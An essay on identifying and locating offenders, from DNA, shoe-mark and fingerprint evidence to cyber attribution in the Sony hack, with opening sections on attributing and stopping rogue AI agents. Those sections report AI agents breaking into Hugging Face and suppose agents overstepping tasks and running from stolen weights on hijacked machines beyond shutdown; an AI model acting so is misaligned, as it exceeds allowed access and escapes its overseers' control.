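# Identifying and locating offenders without bodies: physical forensics, cyber attribution and rogue AI

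## What a body gives investigators, and what attribution means without one

Forensic identification means finding out who committed an act from the traces it left. The parallel task in computer security is attribution, which means establishing who or what is responsible for an act at a stated level (a machine, an account, a person, an organisation). Investigators in both fields have nearly always assumed that a human being was behind the act. That assumption became less safe in July 2026, when AI agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it act on computers as well as write text. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their control.

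An accountancy firm could lose the files of four hundred clients to a burglar who forces a window at night and takes the paper copies, or to an intruder in another country who copies them from the firm's server. The clients suffer about the same harm, since a stranger has their tax returns either way. To deal with either thief, the firm and the police have to complete four steps. Somebody has to notice the theft, and investigators then have to identify the actor (establish who did it), locate him (establish where they can reach him) and hold him so that he stops.

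### The burglar and the intruder, step by step

Staff arriving the morning after a burglary can see the broken window and the empty cabinet. When an intruder copies files, the originals stay on the server, which may look normal. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, points out that investigations usually start when someone notices a computer doing something it should not do. Without such a clue there is no investigation, and if the clue turns up months later, the investigation is much harder.

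Identifying the burglar is easier because he had to be in the room. Edmond Locard, who directed the police laboratory in Lyon, wrote in a manual that a criminal cannot act "without leaving traces of having been on the scene" (Locard, 1939, in *An Exchange in Locard's Own Words (Part 1)*). The manual goes on to list handprints, shoe prints, tooth marks in butter, threads on broken furniture, the mark of a sleeve in the dust on a dresser, and the print a lookout left by sitting on a dusty bench. Later forensic scientists turned this idea into Locard's exchange principle, usually shortened to "every contact leaves a trace". They stressed that material passes both ways, so the burglar leaves fibres on the window frame and carries off splinters of its glass.

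The principle implies that traces exist, but investigators do not always collect them. Kellett, Lagnado and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian network approach to evaluating footwear evidence* that a burglar can wear gloves and may leave no DNA, but can hardly avoid leaving footwear marks and often does not know they are there. Even so, some police forces do not routinely recover these marks.

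Some of these traces also come from features that the burglar cannot change. The ridges on a fingertip stay the same for life, scars aside, whereas a few more weeks of wear can make a shoe unrecognisable, which is why Locard urged haste in taking comparison prints. The DNA that a laboratory profiles also stays the same for practical purposes, and only an identical twin shares it. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the manual that US federal judges use, gives showing that a sample came from one twin and not the other as his example of a demanding case, which might require sequencing the whole genome and experts in fields from embryology to statistics.

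A permanent feature is still not enough to identify someone by itself. Lin points out that without a database for comparison, fingerprints, DNA and typing rhythm can only show that the same unknown person did two things. Police built DNA databases by profiling convicted people and, in some places, people who had only been arrested. A randomised trial has since measured how much DNA from the scene helps.

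The burglar also has to sleep and eat somewhere, and he sees people who know him, so investigators who have his name can usually find his address. Once he is in a cell, his burglaries stop, because there is only one of him.

The remote intruder also has a body, which is why police sometimes arrest hackers. But he was never in the accountants' office, so he left no skin or fibres there. The traces on the server are records that software made, and he could delete some of them and forge others.

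### How far a trace narrows the field

Forensic scientists classify traces by how far they narrow the possible sources. Class evidence, such as a blood type or the marks typical of one make of pistol, narrows the source to a group, while individual evidence points to one member of the group. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), from the same judges' manual, cautions judges about the word "individual". An examiner who calls a feature individual is assuming that nothing else in the world has it, and the guide advises judges to ask what data support the assumption. It cites an FBI study of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated under the microscope, in which DNA analysis showed that nine of the pairs came from different people.

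The likelihood ratio is a better measure of a trace's strength. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is.

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the suspect is the source) ÷ P(evidence | someone else is the source)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side. Above 1 it supports the claim that the suspect is the source, and below 1 it counts against it. Bayes' rule then says how to use it:

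posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the source before anyone looks at this piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Kellett and colleagues supply the figures for a small example. Suppose the burglar left a shoe mark under the window, and its pattern agrees with a suspect's shoe. If his shoe made the mark, the patterns were bound to agree, so the top of the likelihood ratio is 1. If some other shoe made it, the probability of agreement is the share of shoes with that pattern. In a database of 10,000 shoes, 500 have it, so the bottom of the ratio is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Now suppose (this part is invented) that 101 people could have done the burglary and the police have no reason to favour any of them. The prior odds on the suspect are 1 to 100, and multiplying by 20 makes them 20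 to 100. The shoe mark has raised the probability that he is the burglar from about 1% to about 17%, so he is still probably innocent.

An examiner can also find a separate ratio for each of size, wear and damage, and multiply all the ratios together. This is valid only if the features are independent of one another, given whose shoe made the mark. Kellett and colleagues doubt that they always are, because some parts of a sole are damaged more easily than others and the sole's pattern affects what damage appears.

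The most common mistake with such numbers is to leave out the prior odds. The National Academies' guide gives the example of a DNA profile shared by one person in a million. In a country of 300 million, about 300 people would have it. A prosecutor who tells the jury that there is only a one in a million chance that the defendant is not the source has confused the profile's frequency with the probability that someone who matches is not the source. This error is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a likelihood ratio of a million gives posterior odds of 10,000 to 1 that the suspect is the source. If the pool is the whole country, the same ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 300.

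Much of a body's value to investigators lies in those prior odds. The burglar had to be at that window on that night, which rules out nearly everyone on Earth before any forensic work begins. Investigators of a remote intrusion can rule out far fewer people, so evidence of the same quality can settle a burglary but leave an intrusion unresolved.

*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, a 2022 survey, lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that back the likelihood ratio. The ratio is somebody's estimate, though. Kellett and colleagues prefer to count shoe patterns among known offenders rather than in shop sales. If burglars favour a certain trainer, sales data make it look rarer than it is among burglars, and so make a match look stronger. Lund (2022), a statistician at the US standards institute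 NIST, notes that textbooks often imply that a juror should multiply her own prior odds by the expert's ratio. Lund calls this a hybrid modification of Bayes' rule because it combines two people's judgements.

When the evidence is an expert's verdict, researchers can measure the ratio by testing experts on samples of known origin. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) divides the share of same-source pairs that get a given verdict by the share of different-source pairs that get it. The same method would work equally well for any test meant to recognise a hacker or an AI model by its habits.

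Most of what an intruder leaves is class evidence. Lin's examples are a keyboard's language setting and malware previously used mainly by hackers from one country. Typing rhythm might come close to individual evidence, but only if a human is typing.

### Machine, intruder and responsible party

Even with good evidence, an investigator has to decide what to attribute an intrusion to. Lin distinguishes between a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. His invented example is an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic arrives from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, had taken over her computer from one in Greece. The group's head, Sergey, is a friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan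 had complained to Sergey over dinner about some activity at a facility in San Francisco, but they did not discuss hacking.

Finding the machine is mostly technical work, but each stage depends on other people's records. Logs in San Francisco give the internet address of Karen's computer. A lookup service places the address in Arkansas, and a public registry names the internet provider. With a subpoena, investigators can ask the provider which customer had the address at that moment. The provider may not know, because it keeps such logs only briefly or shares one address among many customers. If it does know, investigators can use a search warrant to examine Karen's computer, where they may find malware that contacts an address in Greece. If Karen lived in Brazil, they would need Brazil's cooperation first.

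None of this shows that George was at the keyboard. Someone else could have been sitting there or could have stolen his password. Lin compares this to knowing whose car killed a pedestrian but not who was driving. The most helpful clue in Lin's story comes from outside the computers. American intelligence has infiltrated a private forum where George asked about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack.

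Knowing that George did it does not settle on whose behalf he acted. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them takes political and legal judgement as well as facts. He also cites a real case from 2013, in which the security firm Mandiant traced a long espionage campaign to particular machines and, with high confidence, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant could describe several of the hackers by their online personas but could not be sure of their real names.

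What investigators need to identify depends on their purpose. To cut off an attack in progress, they need to identify the machine involved. Prosecution requires identifying a person, and sanctions usually require identifying a government.

### What "who did it" means for an AI

Lin's middle level of attribution assumes a person at a keyboard. The abstract of the journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* is slightly looser, describing a specific perpetrator, "often a human being pressing the keys". If the perpetrator is an AI agent, this level becomes ambiguous, because "the agent" could refer to several things.

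The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and an instance is one running copy of that model. The developer trains the model, a vendor runs it for customers, and an operator deploys an agent built on it, though one company can do all three.

| Answer | What it picks out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model, identical in every copy | Which copy acted, and who was running it |
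| Instance | One running copy, for as long as it ran | Who started it, and whether other copies are doing the same |
| Account | The customer record under which the model ran | Whether the account holder or a thief was using it |
| Operator | The person or company that deployed the agent | Whether the operator wanted the act |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Who was running it, and for what |

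If an agent copied the accountants' files, an analyst who studies the commands it typed may be able to tell which model it was. That would be useful but very broad class evidence, because a popular model may have millions of instances running on the same day, all with the same weights. Identifying the model usually identifies the developer too, but this can mislead, because someone else may have trained published weights further, and the behaviour in question may come from that later training. Identifying the instance would show exactly which process copied the files, but by then the process may have ended, leaving only its logs to examine.

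If a vendor can match the intrusion to an account, investigators have a name, but the problem of George's password returns. The account holder may be a victim of theft, or an honest operator who asked an agent to tidy up a mailing list and whose agent searched other people's servers for addresses.

With a human culprit, most of these questions have the same answer. The man whose fingerprint is on the window frame is the man who climbed in, and also the man to arrest. Identical twins are the nearest human parallel to instances of an AI model, but twins come in pairs and lead separate lives. Anyone with the model's weights and enough hardware can quickly start another instance, so stopping one achieves much less than jailing a burglar.

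Identifying the responsible party is harder still. In Lin's scheme somebody wanted the intrusion, even if investigators cannot prove who, but perhaps nobody wanted an intrusion by an AI that is rogue in the full sense. Lin discusses two similar situations. In one, a naval captain fires a missile without orders, and by convention his state is responsible unless it can show that he acted alone. In the other, the leader of a loose organisation states a general aim and a subordinate goes further than the leader would have liked, so it is unclear how responsibility is divided between them. An AI agent that oversteps its task looks more like the subordinate. Lawmakers and policymakers would have to choose whether a developer or operator should answer for the agent as a state answers for its navy, and Lin thought it unclear how the naval convention would apply even to ordinary hacking.

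Attribution can also deter future offences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on deterrence several times, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The four steps therefore help deter human offenders. Lin makes a similar point about hackers, who can never be fully confident of staying hidden. An AI could be deterred only if it took the risk of being caught into account and acted to avoid losing something. Even if an AI cannot be deterred, the companies that train and deploy AI systems can be, as long as investigators can connect an act to them.

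To locate and stop a rogue AI, investigators most need to know where its weights are running. If a vendor hosts the model, the weights are on the vendor's machines, and the vendor logs the model's use to an account. The agent may run commands on hijacked computers in six countries, but the model that generates those commands is in a data centre with an owner and an address. Investigators then have to find the right vendor and account, and the vendor can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model. This depends on the vendor having kept the logs and being willing to check them. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were hosted this way, and OpenAI itself was running them.

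A self-hosted model runs on hardware that no vendor monitors. A developer might have published the weights, or someone might have stolen them, possibly the AI itself. The hardware might be rented under a false name or belong to someone like Karen. No company has a record that ties the model's activity to a customer, and none can switch it off. Investigators again have to trace the activity from machine to machine through other people's logs. The last machine has a physical location and police can seize it, but by the time they arrive the weights may also be running somewhere else.

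## DNA and fingerprints at crime scenes

An American trial of DNA testing provides the best measurement of how much a burglar's bodily traces add to an investigation. In the mid-2000s, US police used DNA almost entirely for violent crimes, while British police were already using it for burglaries. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, paid for five communities to try the British approach. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, evaluated the results in *The DNA Field Experiment* (Roman, Reid and colleagues, 2008).

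### A randomised trial of DNA at burglaries

The five sites were Denver, Los Angeles, Orange County, Phoenix and Topeka. Between November 2005 and July 2007, each collected biological material at up to 500 crime scenes, mostly burglaries and thefts from cars. The researchers then randomly divided the cases into two groups. In 1,079 cases, a laboratory tested the material while detectives investigated as usual. In the other 1,081, the material was not tested at first, and detectives had only their ordinary methods, including fingerprints. Because the cases were divided after collection, every case in both groups had biological material that the offender had apparently left behind. Detectives did not know which group a case belonged to for the first months.

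Police identified a suspect in 31% of the tested cases and 12% of the untested ones. They made an arrest in 16% of the tested cases (173 arrests) and 8% of the untested ones (86 arrests).

Taking a case through every stage of DNA processing cost about $1,400. Many cases produced no arrest, so each arrest that would not otherwise have happened cost an average of $14,169. This ranged from $3,679 in Denver to $27,378 in Phoenix, which sent its samples to an outside laboratory. The overall average excludes training, evidence collection, prosecution and prison. However, the National Institute of Justice's *The Next Step* (2008) notes that many cases were still unresolved when data collection ended, so the analysis missed some suspects and arrests.

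Roman and colleagues also followed the tested cases through each stage. The table gives the percentage of all tested cases that reached it.

| Stage reached | All sites | Denver | Los Angeles | Phoenix | Topeka | Orange County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory obtained a DNA profile | 70 | 86 | 89 | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| Profile went into the database | 55 | 82 | 65 | 57 | 34 | 27 |
| Profile matched one on file | 23 | 46 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
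| Match gave police a suspect | 21 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Police arrested that suspect | 14 | 34 | 21 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

(Another table in the same report puts suspects found through a match at 16%, not 21%. The comparison between the two groups does not depend on which is right.)

Orange County did badly partly because it was using the trial to test whether cells from touched objects were worth collecting. They usually were not, and blood and saliva were much more likely to give a usable profile. Topeka police identified a suspect in 16% of cases but made an arrest in only 4%, because a database match there was not enough for an arrest warrant. Across all five sites, police arrested about 70% of the suspects they identified through the database. Some of the others could not be found, and some were already in prison for something more serious.

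Roman and colleagues report that DNA was at least five times as likely as fingerprints to identify a suspect. DNA identified one in 16% of cases and fingerprints in 3%, but police had collected fingerprints at only a third of the scenes. In cases with both kinds of evidence, the figures were 16% and 8%, so "twice as likely" is fairer. All the scenes were included in the trial because they had biological material, and fingerprints might do better elsewhere. The researchers could not explain why fingerprints did worse, given that the fingerprint database was larger than the DNA database.

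They regard their results as a lower bound on what DNA could achieve, because four of the sites were experimenting with new procedures and Denver, which experimented least, did best. This seems optimistic, because Denver already had substantial experience with DNA in such cases and a policy of pursuing suspects aggressively. A police force that paid for the laboratory work but didn't follow up on the results might do no better than Topeka.

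### How a stain leads to a name

A forensic laboratory normally measures the lengths of short repeated DNA sequences at a fixed set of places where people vary a great deal, rather than reading a person's whole genome. It records each length as a number, and the resulting profile is short enough for a computer to compare with millions of others. The laboratory copies the DNA chemically before measuring it, so even a microscopic sample may be enough.

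*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) describes how Denmark analyses DNA from crime scenes. The laboratory runs two independent analyses and checks the result against its own staff's profiles, in case one of them contaminated the sample. It then estimates how strong the evidence is and reports to the police. The process usually takes up to four weeks.

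A DNA database stores profiles from people and from crime scenes in separate sections. Police may match a new crime scene profile to a person already in the database, or link a newly added person to a scene from years earlier. Two scenes can also match each other, which shows that the same offender was at both. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008) reported that a sample from one burglary in Orange County helped solve three more burglaries and a homicide.

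A match does not prove the person committed the crime. In the American trial, a state laboratory verified each match, and then a detective had to consider whether the person could be the offender. Sometimes the profile belonged to the homeowner or a police officer. After an arrest, the local laboratory tested a fresh sample from the suspect to confirm the match.

Because the search covers only people already on file, it tends to find those with long records. In the trial, suspects whom police found through the database had an average of 5.6 earlier felony arrests, compared with 1.7 for suspects in the untested cases. (Criminal histories were available for fewer than half of the suspects.)

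Since a person's DNA stays the same, police can also wait a long time for a match. A dried stain can remain usable for decades if stored properly. Meanwhile, laboratories learn to work with smaller samples and DNA databases grow. By the end of 2015, the American database held 12.1 million profiles of convicted offenders.

### The Golden State Killer

Between the mid-1970s and 1986 one man committed at least 13 murders and about 50 rapes in California. By 2001 DNA had shown that the same man committed a series of rapes in the north of the state and a series of murders in the south. Investigators had his DNA profile, but he was not in any police database, so in 2018 they looked for his relatives instead.

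An ordinary police profile is poor at finding distant relatives because it covers so few places in the genome. Genealogy companies test hundreds of thousands of places, which is enough to show the long stretches of DNA that cousins inherit from a shared ancestor. The length of these stretches roughly indicates how closely two people are related. Third cousins, who have a pair of great-great-grandparents in common, share a little under 1% of their DNA on average.

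The investigators had a laboratory prepare this more detailed profile from a sample that police had kept since a 1980 murder. They uploaded it to GEDmatch, a website where people compare their results from commercial tests, and found several distant cousins of the killer. With the help of a genealogist, Barbara Rae-Venter, they used public records to trace the cousins' shared ancestors and then those ancestors' living descendants. They ruled out people of the wrong sex or age and those who had not lived in the right places.

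This led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a 72-year-old former police officer living in a Sacramento suburb near many of the early attacks. Officers followed him and took DNA from his car door handle, then from a tissue in his rubbish. Both samples matched the killer's profile. They arrested him in April 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2020.

The cousins' DNA led investigators only to a family. They needed facts about a man's body and life, such as his age and where he had lived in the 1970s, to pick him out from his relatives. Comparing his discarded DNA directly with the crime scene DNA then gave them strong evidence. A cousin who uploads her results also exposes innocent relatives who never agreed to it. In 2019, GEDmatch changed its rules so that police could search only the profiles of users who had opted in.

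### Whether databases prevent crime

A database might also prevent offences, because a burglar who has given a DNA sample knows that any DNA he leaves at a crime scene could identify him. This effect is hard to measure because researchers usually see a crime in a person's record only if police catch him, and the database makes that more likely. If being added to the database halved the number of crimes a person committed but doubled his chance of being caught for each one, his conviction record would look much the same.

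Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, compared similar prisoners released just before and just after American states widened their DNA databases. Those released after the change had to give a sample, while most of those released before it did not. In records from seven states, the requirement reduced the share of serious violent offenders convicted again within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, the share fell by 6%, with weaker evidence. Doleac treats both figures as lower bounds on deterrence because the samples should also have helped police catch reoffenders, which would raise convictions.

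One reason for caution about the published study is that an earlier working paper found the opposite effect. Doleac (2012) found that profiled violent offenders were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without a profile, and suggested that better detection outweighed deterrence.

Data from Denmark allow a cleaner test that can separate the two effects. Until May 2005, Danish police could register suspects only in a limited number of very serious cases. A new law then let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charges that led to registration rose from 4% to almost 40% by October. Anker and colleagues compared men aged 18 to 30 whom police had charged in the two years on either side of the change, leaving out the summer of 2005 because police were slow to start using the new rules. Their sample included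 66,911 charges against 38,674 men.

Registration reduced the probability of a conviction for a new crime within a year by 6.5 percentage points from a baseline of about 15%, which is the 42% reduction given in the paper's abstract. After three years the reduction was smaller, at 4.7 points from a baseline of 37.5%, or about 13%, and only marginally significant.

Anker and colleagues used the laboratory's delay to separate deterrence from detection. If police charged someone within three weeks of a crime, a database match had almost certainly not led them to that person, so any fall in convictions from these fast cases must come from deterrence. In slower cases, deterrence should reduce convictions and detection should increase them. In the first year, convictions from fast cases fell by 43%, while those from slower cases hardly changed, which suggests that the two effects roughly cancelled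 out in the slower cases.

Over three years, registration prevented an estimated 0.52 crimes per man, a 32% fall from a baseline of 1.63. It also led police to solve about 0.08 more crimes per man, so the deterrent effect was much larger.

They express the relationship as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in the chance of being caught:

elasticity = (change in crime ÷ baseline crime) ÷ (change in detection probability ÷ baseline detection probability)

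The database helped Danish police solve nearly 5 more crimes per 100 baseline crimes. They solved about 40 per 100 without it, so the detection probability rose by roughly 12%. Dividing −32% by 12% gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

Anker and colleagues estimated those 1.63 crimes by scaling up convictions according to the share of reported crimes that police solve. They assumed that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes by the same proportion. If the two proportions differed by 20%, the elasticity would be between −2.4 and −2.9. A bigger uncertainty is what the men believed, because deterrence depends on the risk a person thinks he is taking. Some may have overestimated what a DNA database could do.

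These results come from people who had already faced at least one serious charge, and the effect of DNA databases on total crime is less certain. Doleac estimated that the growth of the average state database between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by between 7% and 45%. Burglary was the only type of crime with no significant reduction. Doleac suggests that laboratories gave samples from violent crimes priority over those from burglaries, or that new burglars replaced the ones who stopped. In Denmark, reported burglaries did fall by 5–10% after the reform, but this is a simple before-and-after comparison.

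Even so, adding a profile is cheap. Doleac estimates that preventing one serious offence costs under $600 with a DNA database, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with more police officers.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

A fingerprint search also starts with a computer, which compares the print from the scene with those on file and returns a list of the most similar ones. An examiner then looks at these and decides whether one of them came from the same finger. Prints from crime scenes are often smudged or partial, and examiners have no numerical standard for how much agreement is enough for a match.

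The best-known mistake followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, and the FBI's computer returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners decided the print was his. The Spanish police told the FBI in April that they disagreed, but the FBI arrested him in May and held him for two weeks. He went home after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

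A large database makes this kind of mistake easier, because a search through millions of people will probably find somebody with a very similar print. The Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI examiners had let Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the smudged one. The later examiners also knew what the first had concluded. A court-appointed expert working for the defence agreed with the FBI's identification.

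After the Mayfield case, an FBI committee recommended testing how accurate examiners were. In 2009, before anyone had published a large test, the National Academies reviewed all of forensic science. Their committee concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of the FBI's test. The 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints, some from the same finger and some from different fingers. For the different-finger pairs, the researchers chose difficult ones from the results of an FBI database search. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They missed true matches far more often, wrongly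 excluding the right finger in 7.5% of same-finger comparisons, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once.

No two examiners made the same false positive error, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's verdict would probably have caught each error. The FBI examiners who gave second and third opinions on Mayfield did know the first verdict. The test may also overstate examiners' accuracy, because most participants were volunteers and all knew they were being tested. On the other hand, it left out the checks that laboratories normally add.

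In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods for President Obama. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but thought errors were probably more common than jurors assumed. Allowing for chance, it calculated that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI's data, and 1 in 18 based on data from another crime laboratory. The council also accepted DNA analysis of samples from one or two people, but did not think anyone had shown that examiners' subjective judgements about complex mixtures were valid. Objects that several people have touched can easily produce such mixtures.

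The FBI has since repeated its test with a newer and larger database. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each. In 80 of those pairs, the two prints came from different fingers. The examiners did not know this proportion, according to To and Cuellar's (2026) description of the data, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

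| Examiner's verdict | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that a bigger database led to more false matches, though they had worried that it would by producing more convincing lookalikes.

Dividing 62.6% by 0.2% gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 300 for an examiner's verdict of a match. If the prior odds that a suspect left the print were 1 to 100, the verdict would raise them to about 3 to 1, which is good evidence but far from certain. The true ratio for a typical suspect is probably higher, since most people's prints are not close lookalikes. The ratio also varies between examiners. One participant made most of the false matches in the 2025 study, so the ratio for the rest is at least twice as high. A court would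 ideally know the error rate of the specific examiner giving evidence.

For unsolved crimes, fingerprint searches more often miss the right person than match the wrong one, although false matches get most of the attention because they can put innocent people in prison. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarised a test in which examiners searched a database for the source of each print. They made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of prints whose source was in the database. They rejected the right candidate only twice when the computer listed it, so nearly all the misses must have happened because the computer did not list the right person.

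### How police solve most crimes

When police solve a crime, they usually do so without waiting for laboratory results. Danish police bring about 80% of their charges within three weeks of the crime, which is usually too soon for a DNA match to have helped. They may have caught the suspect in the act, or the victim may have known the suspect.

Peter Greenwood and Joan Petersilia reached a similar conclusion in 1975, long before DNA testing, in a study of American detectives for the RAND Corporation. They found that solving a case depended most on what the victim told the first patrol officer to arrive. If the victim could not say who had done it, detectives usually did not find out. In a 2010 study of five American jurisdictions, Joseph Peterson and colleagues found that police had collected physical evidence in nearly every homicide but in only about a fifth of burglaries.

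This helps to explain why police solve a much larger share of violent crimes than of burglaries. Anker and colleagues put the Danish clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, at 82% for violent crime and about 30% for property crime, after leaving out offences such as bicycle theft that police hardly ever solve. A violent offender usually has to come close to his victim, who may recognise or describe him, whereas a burglar usually chooses an empty building, so there may be no witness.

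American police do worse, clearing between half and three-fifths of murders in recent years but only about one burglary in seven, according to FBI figures. The clearance rate for burglary has changed little since 2005, when it was 12.6%, even though DNA databases have grown enormously since then.

The Field Experiment suggests why the databases have not made more difference. DNA testing raised the share of cases with a suspect by 19 percentage points, but only at scenes where police had found biological material. Roman and colleagues did not know in how many burglaries police would find it, but they cite British figures showing that police collected DNA at 12% of crime scenes in 2004–05, after a national campaign to collect more. If the same proportion held for American burglaries, testing every sample would add 19 points in 12% of cases, or a little over 2 points overall, and police would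 still have no suspect in more than four out of five burglaries.

Clearance rates also count only the crimes that people report. In 2005 Americans reported about 2.2 million burglaries to the police, but a national survey of victims estimated that about 3.5 million took place. Police made roughly 300,000 arrests for burglary that year, about one for every twelve burglaries in the survey's estimate.

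## Naming human hackers: Sony Pictures, the 2018 Olympics and Bitfinex

Investigators of a remote intrusion have no blood or fingerprints to test, and usually no witness, but they have still named some hackers. In 2018 the FBI named a North Korean programmer over attacks on Sony Pictures and others. In 2020 American prosecutors named six Russian officers they accused of attacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics. In 2022 federal agents arrested a New York couple over bitcoin stolen from the Bitfinex exchange, the only one of the three cases in which anyone went to prison.

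### From Sony's malware to a programmer in Dalian

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures logged in to find a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The intruders had stolen unreleased films and confidential files, and their malware made thousands of computers unusable. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. The US government blamed North Korea within a month but did not charge an individual, Park Jin Hyok, until June 2018.

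The evidence is in *Criminal Complaint* (2018), a sworn statement of more than 170 pages by FBI agent Nathan Shields. It also covers the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them. The FBI used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. Shields had to show only probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant, and no defence lawyer has tested his evidence at a trial.

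He first had to show that one group was behind all three attacks, and he relied partly on shared code. Malware from Bangladesh Bank contained a function that deleted files beyond recovery. It overwrote each file with random data and gave it a random name of the same length before deleting it. Analysts found the same function in malware from banks in Vietnam and the Philippines. It was also in a sample that an unknown person had uploaded to a public malware library, and that sample shared its underlying framework with a worm from Sony's network. Some of the evidence survived by luck. The thieves had set one of their programs to be deleted at 6 a.m. on 6 February 2016, but the bank's staff shut down the server the day before, and the deletion failed when they restarted the server.

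A table of 75 numerical codes gave a stronger link. When two computers start an encrypted connection, they agree on a method of encryption, and each method has a standard code. Some of the group's malware imitated this exchange to make its traffic look ordinary, choosing codes from the table at random. Analysts found the same table in malware found at Sony and two Asian banks, and in an early version of WannaCry. Many of the samples never used the table. The most likely explanation is that the programmers built all of these programs from one private library of code and included the table by accident.

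Shields argues that it would have been very hard for someone else to copy parts of the finished malware. Compiling a program (translating the programmer's code into machine instructions) rearranges it so much that taking it apart and rebuilding it would have produced visibly different code. A forger would also have had to notice a table that did nothing. The shared code is good evidence that the attacks had the same authors, but it is class evidence, because it points to anyone who had access to the library.

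Investigators used evidence from the servers to narrow the group of suspects further. The intruders usually hid their location by routing traffic through commercial proxy services, or through strangers' computers that they had infected with a worm called Brambul. The worm emailed the password of each computer it broke into to accounts the intruders controlled. But they sometimes connected directly from North Korea. One North Korean internet address was used to scan a Sony web server two months before the attack became visible, and to open several of the accounts involved.

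North Korea has only 1,024 internet addresses of its own, and in 2014 and 2015 the group's activity came from four of them. In March 2016 the activity at all four moved to new addresses, each higher than the old one by the same number. It looks as if somebody renumbered an office network. Shields says that very few North Koreans can use the open internet and that those with access assume the government is watching them, so he infers that the government approved of the activity. In most other countries, an address would have left investigators with far more suspects.

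The group also mixed up its victims. Someone inside Bangladesh Bank's network tried to log in under the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account there. The exchange was another of the group's targets, and Shields thinks an intruder managing several break-ins at once used the wrong credentials. Records from companies that manage web addresses supported this, because one device or set of devices had controlled addresses found at both victims.

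### The accounts that led to Park

None of this gave the FBI a name. To find one, agents followed connections between email and social media accounts, mostly using records kept by companies such as Google and Facebook.

| Account | What people used it for | How it connects to the next one |
|---|---|---|
| "Andoson David" on Facebook | Posting links to malware on the pages of actors in *The Interview* | Someone registered it with the email account tty198410 |
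| tty198410, in the name "Kim Hyon Woo" | Registering and recovering other accounts used in the attacks | It shared a password-protected archive with ttykim1018 |
| ttykim1018 | Correspondence connected to Chosun Expo, Park's employer | It had the same recovery address as business2008it |
| business2008it, in the name "Jin Hyok Park" | Chosun Expo's paid programming work | Its user introduced himself by that name |

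Recovery addresses were especially useful to investigators. Email providers ask new customers for a second address in case they forget their password, so anyone who opens dozens of false accounts needs recovery addresses for them. The group often gave an address it already had, which left the provider with a record linking the two accounts.

Another connection came from a phishing email, a message meant to trick its recipient into opening malware or giving away a password. On 6 September 2014, Facebook warned tty198410 that a new device had opened Andoson David's account. Six hours later, someone used a third account to send tty198410 a copy of the warning, evidently as a trial run, with a different link behind the log-in button and the name of one of the film's actors at the top. In January 2015, someone used the third account to write to employees of Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant,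 and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the applicant's "résumé".

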